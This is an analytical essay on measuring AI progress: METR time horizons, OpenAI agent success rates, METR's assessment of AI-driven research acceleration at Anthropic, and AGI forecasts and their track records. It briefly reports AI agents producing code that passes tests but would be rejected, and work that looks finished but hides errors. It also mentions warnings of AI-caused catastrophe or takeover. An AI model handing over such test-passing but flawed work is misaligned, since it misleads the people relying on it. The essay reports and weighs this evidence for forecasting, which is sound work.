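The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the series allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its longest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter relative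 to the others than they really are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

### Work without a clear right answer

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Workers often have to find out what needs doing, agree on it with others and change course halfway, and people may still disagree about whether the result is good. Even in programming, automatic scoring can overrate the work. METR's *Notes* describes a study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

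In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI, and the METR researchers who graded them considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he was not surprised that models fell short on them.

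The models may have failed partly because they lacked context that METR's researchers have, such as which tests they need and which they have already tried. But an employer using the models would face the same problem, and designing good tests is a large part of AI research.

### How agents do inside AI companies

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents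 still have trouble planning experiments, and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

These figures are rough. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first report in the series, another AI agent judges whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and the results exclude uncertain cases. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so if they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' abilities.

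METR's formula can turn the November figures into approximate horizons. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 10 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The 50% horizon was doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curve from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes. But they suggest that agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones.

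The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion from OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Because METR cannot measure the newest models reliably, some forecasters estimate their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They extrapolate from the past relationship between ECI scores and horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that this method gives the best model on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data, and 177 times his estimate of about 9 minutes from Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

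Naam lists three objections to his own comparison. One is that ECI may be the wrong measure, because it includes tests of knowledge and mathematics, and a model can improve greatly at those without getting better at long projects. This would be a flaw in the 26.7-hour estimate but would not affect METR's own measurements.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may have the best model in the world, well ahead of the ones OpenAI and Google use. Naam's figures allow a partial check. When he estimated horizons from the ECI scores of the companies' own models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The difference between models therefore accounts for a factor of about four, and a large gap remains.

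The most interesting objection is that some tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of a company's requests cannot succeed, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. Given GPT-5's curve, that would cut its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5, but its 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how often people succeed at the same requests.

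Another difference is that METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates concern work that its own researchers would otherwise do. A job that takes an insider 12 minutes might take a newcomer an hour. Together, these differences probably explain much of Naam's gap, but not all of it. He is right that anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast of ordinary office work will expect far too much, at least when the work has to be right most of the time.

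Agents can be useful even with a short 80% horizon. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. Asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's staff. When checking results and discarding failures takes little effort, an agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work.

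### How AI could speed up AI research

AI systems that fall well short of AGI could bring it closer by speeding up the search for whatever is missing, such as a method of continual learning. Suppose the remaining research would take ten years at the 2025 pace. If AI raised the pace to two times the 2025 level in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, researchers would finish in two and a half years.

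Better AI makes research faster, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose each one makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next takes 1.2 times as much work. If the first improvement takes 12 months, the second takes 9.6 and the third 7.7, and any number of improvements would fit into five years, though in practice something else would set a limit first. If each improvement instead takes 1.8 times as much work as the one before, the first three take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows down even though AI helps more and more. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a formal model of whether such feedback could sustain itself in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 post listed among METR's notes. The answer depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is difficult to measure because past gains in algorithmic efficiency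 came while companies were also hiring researchers and buying chips, which obscures how much extra research each gain required.

The loop can also slow down because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose researchers spend 60% of a project writing code and analyzing results, and 40% waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 46% as long as before, so research goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time at all, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects compute to become a more important limit. The number of experiments per researcher at the company reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

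Researchers could get around a shortage of chips by running smaller or better-chosen experiments, perhaps with AI's help. This works less well if the benefits of the most valuable improvements appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

Research judgment may be the tighter limit. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. The models also failed to design a single useful test for METR, which suggests the same limit.

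This weakness matters for the argument that automated research will supply what current methods lack. Speeding up the coding for a known idea is easier than inventing a way to learn from a few examples, so an AI company could make much faster progress on benchmarks without finding such a method any sooner. But researchers who spend less time on code can test more of their own ideas, including the strange ones, and some of the necessary judgment may consist of trying many things and measuring which work.

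Restricting one model may slow the loop in which AI helps develop better AI less than it seems to. In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the training workloads it analyzed, the number of chips assigned to those models then fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but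 Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was highly uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It covers only well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Different analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

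METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute, but Anthropic's compute was still growing, so it doesn't show that progress would continue if that growth stopped.

METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. People still directed most of the work. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. Anthropic published these figures in September and used its own models to make the ratings.

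Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls and interviews, those who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a small, vaguely worded survey in an earlier risk report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already doubted a fourfold gain. Taken literally, a gain that large would mean AI helped the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

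Still, AI could make some tasks 12 times as fast and only about double the overall pace of research. This would happen if those tasks made up 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before.

Anthropic's code output suggests a similar figure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models put the gain per researcher at more than twofold. For example, if code contributes a third of research output in such a model, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is easy to doubt because agents can produce a lot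 of unneeded code.

### How far to trust the estimate

Toby Ord has the strongest objection to the benchmark evidence. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. After adjusting for that jump, scores have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. *Over eight months of progress in two* makes a similar point and speculates that Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations to train. If that was unusually large for Anthropic, later models may improve more slowly. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection, because one exceptionally large run can occur while training compute is growing at its ordinary rate.

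Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. He is right, but this means outsiders have to trust METR about the rest. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

METR also got an acceleration of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

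Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and train on them. Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR noted that mathematics scores were not improving much faster than before, even while AI was helping to solve famous open problems.

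METR saw no bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. In the passages thezvi quotes, METR adds that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and that it isn't confident in its current view. Outsiders can't check this assessment because Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that a full account would have been commercially sensitive and would have shown others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development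 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Naam called the redactions irresponsible.

Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and it has promised stronger security by the time it gets there. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the speedup was already above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

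METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the automated R&D threshold. METR's findings led several forecasters to predict advanced AI sooner, as thezvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold and is evaluating the implications.

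## What do researchers and forecasters expect, and how reliable are they?

Forecasts for the arrival of AGI range from next year to the next century, and several prominent forecasters changed theirs in November 2026. Critics of scaling more often cite an older figure, that 76% of AI researchers doubt current methods will lead to AGI.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and got 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students. When asked how likely scaling up current AI approaches was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

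The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the share who chose AGI was between those two, the 76% represents only 130 to 200 people.

The question was about whether current approaches would be enough, not when AGI would arrive, so someone who expected AGI in 2028 but thought it needed one more invention would have answered "unlikely". The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous. AAAI prepared the report between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when reasoning models were new, so some respondents may have had only pretraining in mind. Most respondents also didn't regard AGI as the field's main goal. As van der Weij points out in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and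 benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

Since the survey, models have done things that many skeptics thought were beyond them, but nobody has built a system that most researchers call AGI, so the 76% could still be right. Some of the other answers are hard to score. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning. It isn't obvious how to calculate that share for a system like AlphaProof, in which a neural network searches for mathematical proofs and a symbolic program checks them.

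### Current forecasts

AI Impacts, a research organization, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a panel of experts alongside superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The AI Futures Project builds models of AI progress, and published its latest dates on November 10, in a post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Anthropic is the only AI company with an official date, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

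| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | Median 2116 |
| FRI's experts | Spring 2026 | AI is better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
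| FRI's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" passes a set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | The "first general AI system" passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
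| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030, possibly 2027 |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |
| Effective Altruism Forum essay | November 2025 | AGI | Under 1 in 5,000 before the end of 2034 |

The forecasts in the first two rows differ, although they come from the same survey and a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time it takes to put a technology to use, but the survey told respondents to consider what was feasible in both cases, not what employers would adopt. Respondents seem not to have had a settled view of when either would happen, and gave different answers when the question made them think about occupations.

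Smaller changes in wording matter too. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening by a given year. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but Sarma and colleagues report that the framing can move it by 10 to 15 years. The medians also shifted between surveys a year apart. The date by which machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

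FRI's dates assume that AGI will arrive before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that condition. The panel's median estimate of the chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 is 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

Some forecasting questions are about people's opinions of AI rather than AI itself. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* canvassed 231 experts in 2023, asking whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had arrived. Of these experts, 45% called it likely and 49% unlikely. Some who said "unlikely" may have expected AGI by 2040 but not agreement about it. That position seems sensible now that philosophers are arguing over whether GPT-4.5 qualified as AGI.

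The forecasts in the table differ for reasons beyond their definitions. FRI and the AI Futures Project both ask about expert-level work that doesn't need a body. The AI Futures Project sets the higher standard, a system that beats the top human experts at virtually every task, yet it expects this about twenty years sooner. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, and especially about how much AI will speed up its own development.

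### Who changed their minds in November

The AI Futures Project's forecast centers on when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. In the November update, all of the forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

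Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report on Anthropic influenced them more than any other piece of evidence. They calculate from METR's estimate that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

They then made new forecasts in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. They got the earliest date, February 2027, by running their old model many times with different assumptions and taking the median of the runs that matched METR's estimate.

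The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from filtering the model's runs, which assumes that the model is right and that something it gave a 4% chance happened anyway. The model may instead be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with it but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. The methods also overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Two rely on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, and a third relies on Anthropic's own ratings of its research.

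The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions before. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, had AI research taking off in 2027. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to help less with research before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly earlier again, and admitted that nobody knew what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any would. METR's report then contradicted the assumption behind most of the December delay. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a reader who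 consulted the project once a year would have got very different answers.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, also became much more alarmed. Speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months AI would cause a disaster that killed very large numbers of people, or that someone or something would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). His warning was not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Dwarkesh Patel also moved his forecast earlier, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics.

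thezvi thinks these revisions go in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also asks why METR's report was news to anyone. As thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

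Naam drew the opposite lesson from November's data and urged forecasters to give more weight to how agents perform in real work. OpenAI's figures partly support him. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its own models were improving. The result came out on November 18, eight days after the AI Futures Project's update. If AI is now speeding up research everywhere, OpenAI should have found a larger increase, unless Anthropic is well ahead or one of the two measurements is misleading.

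### How good are their records?

Nobody can have a track record of predicting AGI's arrival until it arrives. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The best substitute is to check how accurately forecasters predicted smaller developments.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest behind. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and so was Todd himself. These are some of the forecasts for the end of 2026:

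| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than two years after the survey. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

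According to Todd, company leaders were the main group whose predictions were too early, and only slightly. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. But a threefold delay is small only when the forecast covers a short period. In March 2025, Anthropic officially forecast early 2027, about 22 months away. If that took three times as long, the date would be September 2030.

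Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and was checking his own forecasts along with everyone else's, so he is not a neutral judge. Most of his measures are test scores and revenue, which have grown especially fast. Where he looked at the wider economy, forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. This pattern is consistent with experts underestimating what AI can do on tests but being roughly right about how slowly it changes ordinary work.

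Other results mostly support him. FRI, which runs the panel that Todd belongs to, also concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. But the optimists did worse over a different period. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. By METR's rough estimates, a model passed eight hours six months later, so the fast forecast was too early by only about half a year.

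Kokotajlo has one of the better records. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an account of the next five years that got much right, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He got some dates wrong and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never came. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so his assessment is not independent. The *AI 2027* scenario has also been fairly accurate. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted.

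When the AI Futures Project first graded *AI 2027*, it found that AI's help with research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, as Second Thoughts pointed out, but benchmark scores and data center construction made the average much higher. The project now believes that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario. Such a quick change suggests that this effect is either accelerating sharply or very hard to estimate, and the November forecasts depend mostly on it.

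Earlier predictions of imminent AGI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In July 2020 Elon Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that a forecast made now is wrong. Someone who always said "within twenty years" would be wrong for decades and then right. Today's forecasts should be judged on their evidence. Unlike Simon, today's forecasters have measured trends and machines that can do a great deal of skilled work, but they have no agreed way to tell how much of AGI is still missing.

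### Money, friendships and shared evidence

Company leaders have an interest in predicting AGI soon because their companies need investors to pay for enormous data centers. Their critics have interests too. Yann LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for a company built on the idea that language models are not enough, and Marcus has argued publicly since 2022 that scaling will fail. Among forecasters, Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project works at an investment firm that put money into Anthropic early on. The Mother Jones article discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

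But company leaders also know more than outsiders, because they have seen unreleased models. If Todd is right, a reader who ignored their forecasts and relied on disinterested ones would have been less accurate. It makes more sense to allow for their predictions coming true later than they say, and to give more weight to claims that outsiders can check.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs Anthropic's permission for access and has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. One co-author of its report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR says its rules would now require that person to step aside. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. People who know each other and read the same reports are likely to make the same mistakes, though none of this suggests that anyone was dishonest.

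If ten forecasters revise their dates after one report, the public has only one new piece of evidence. This matters when counting how many experts changed their minds in November, after a report whose most important parts Anthropic redacted. FRI's panel and the AAAI survey include more people from outside this circle, though many of them have less access to the newest systems. Selection probably skews the results in both directions. People who think AGI is close are more likely to take jobs forecasting it, and academics who dislike the direction of the field may be more likely to fill in a survey about it.

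### Does the need for a new method mean a long wait?

Several leaders of the field think something is still missing. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he would bet that "there is another new architecture to find" that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, interpreted this as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The title overstates what Altman said. The transformer improved on the LSTM by making better use of compute, so a similar advance could bring AGI sooner without being necessary for it.

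Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closer to what Marcus has in mind. In December 2025 he said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He also said that companies should push scaling as far as it would go, because scaled-up systems would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that the field was returning to an "age of research" after years of scaling. He expected it to take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

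Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the need for a new method is no reason to expect a long wait. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If T is the number of years since the last breakthrough, one version of the rule is

chance of waiting more than t further years = T / (T + t)

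The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, in May 2026, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010.

| Size of the breakthrough needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As large as deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Astral Codex Ten emphasizes the first column, since a 25% chance within three to five years is too large to ignore. But the last column follows from the same formula, so anyone who accepts the formula should also accept a 25% chance that the next breakthrough as large as the transformer will come after 2053.

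Readers objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a single interval is hardly any evidence. One defender replied that the rule is meant for cases where we know almost nothing. For example, a video game player who has waited a long time for a random prize, without knowing the odds, should expect to wait even longer. But we know more than that about AI research, and the result depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If we count the long reasoning that arrived in 2024 as one, T is only two years, and the rule gives a 25% chance of another advance of that size within eight months.

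Alexander's better argument is that laboratories could scale up a new method faster than they scaled up the transformer. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that time to scaling up. Laboratories now have the computers to test a promising method at full size almost at once. He also expects that if scaling stops working, they will search harder and find a replacement within months among existing ideas.

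Discovering a new method may not be easy. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes, observes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide but took researchers many years to work out. According to Astral Codex Ten's readers, Byrnes argues that no amount of reinforcement learning will turn a system that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning, so training would have to start again from the beginning. A laboratory could then reuse its chips but perhaps not its models. The commenter thinks researchers could probably combine a new method with language models, which would save much of the earlier work.

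Alexander expects companies to find a new method when they need one. Continual learning is a partial test of this, because companies already want models that learn on the job but have yet to show a method that works.
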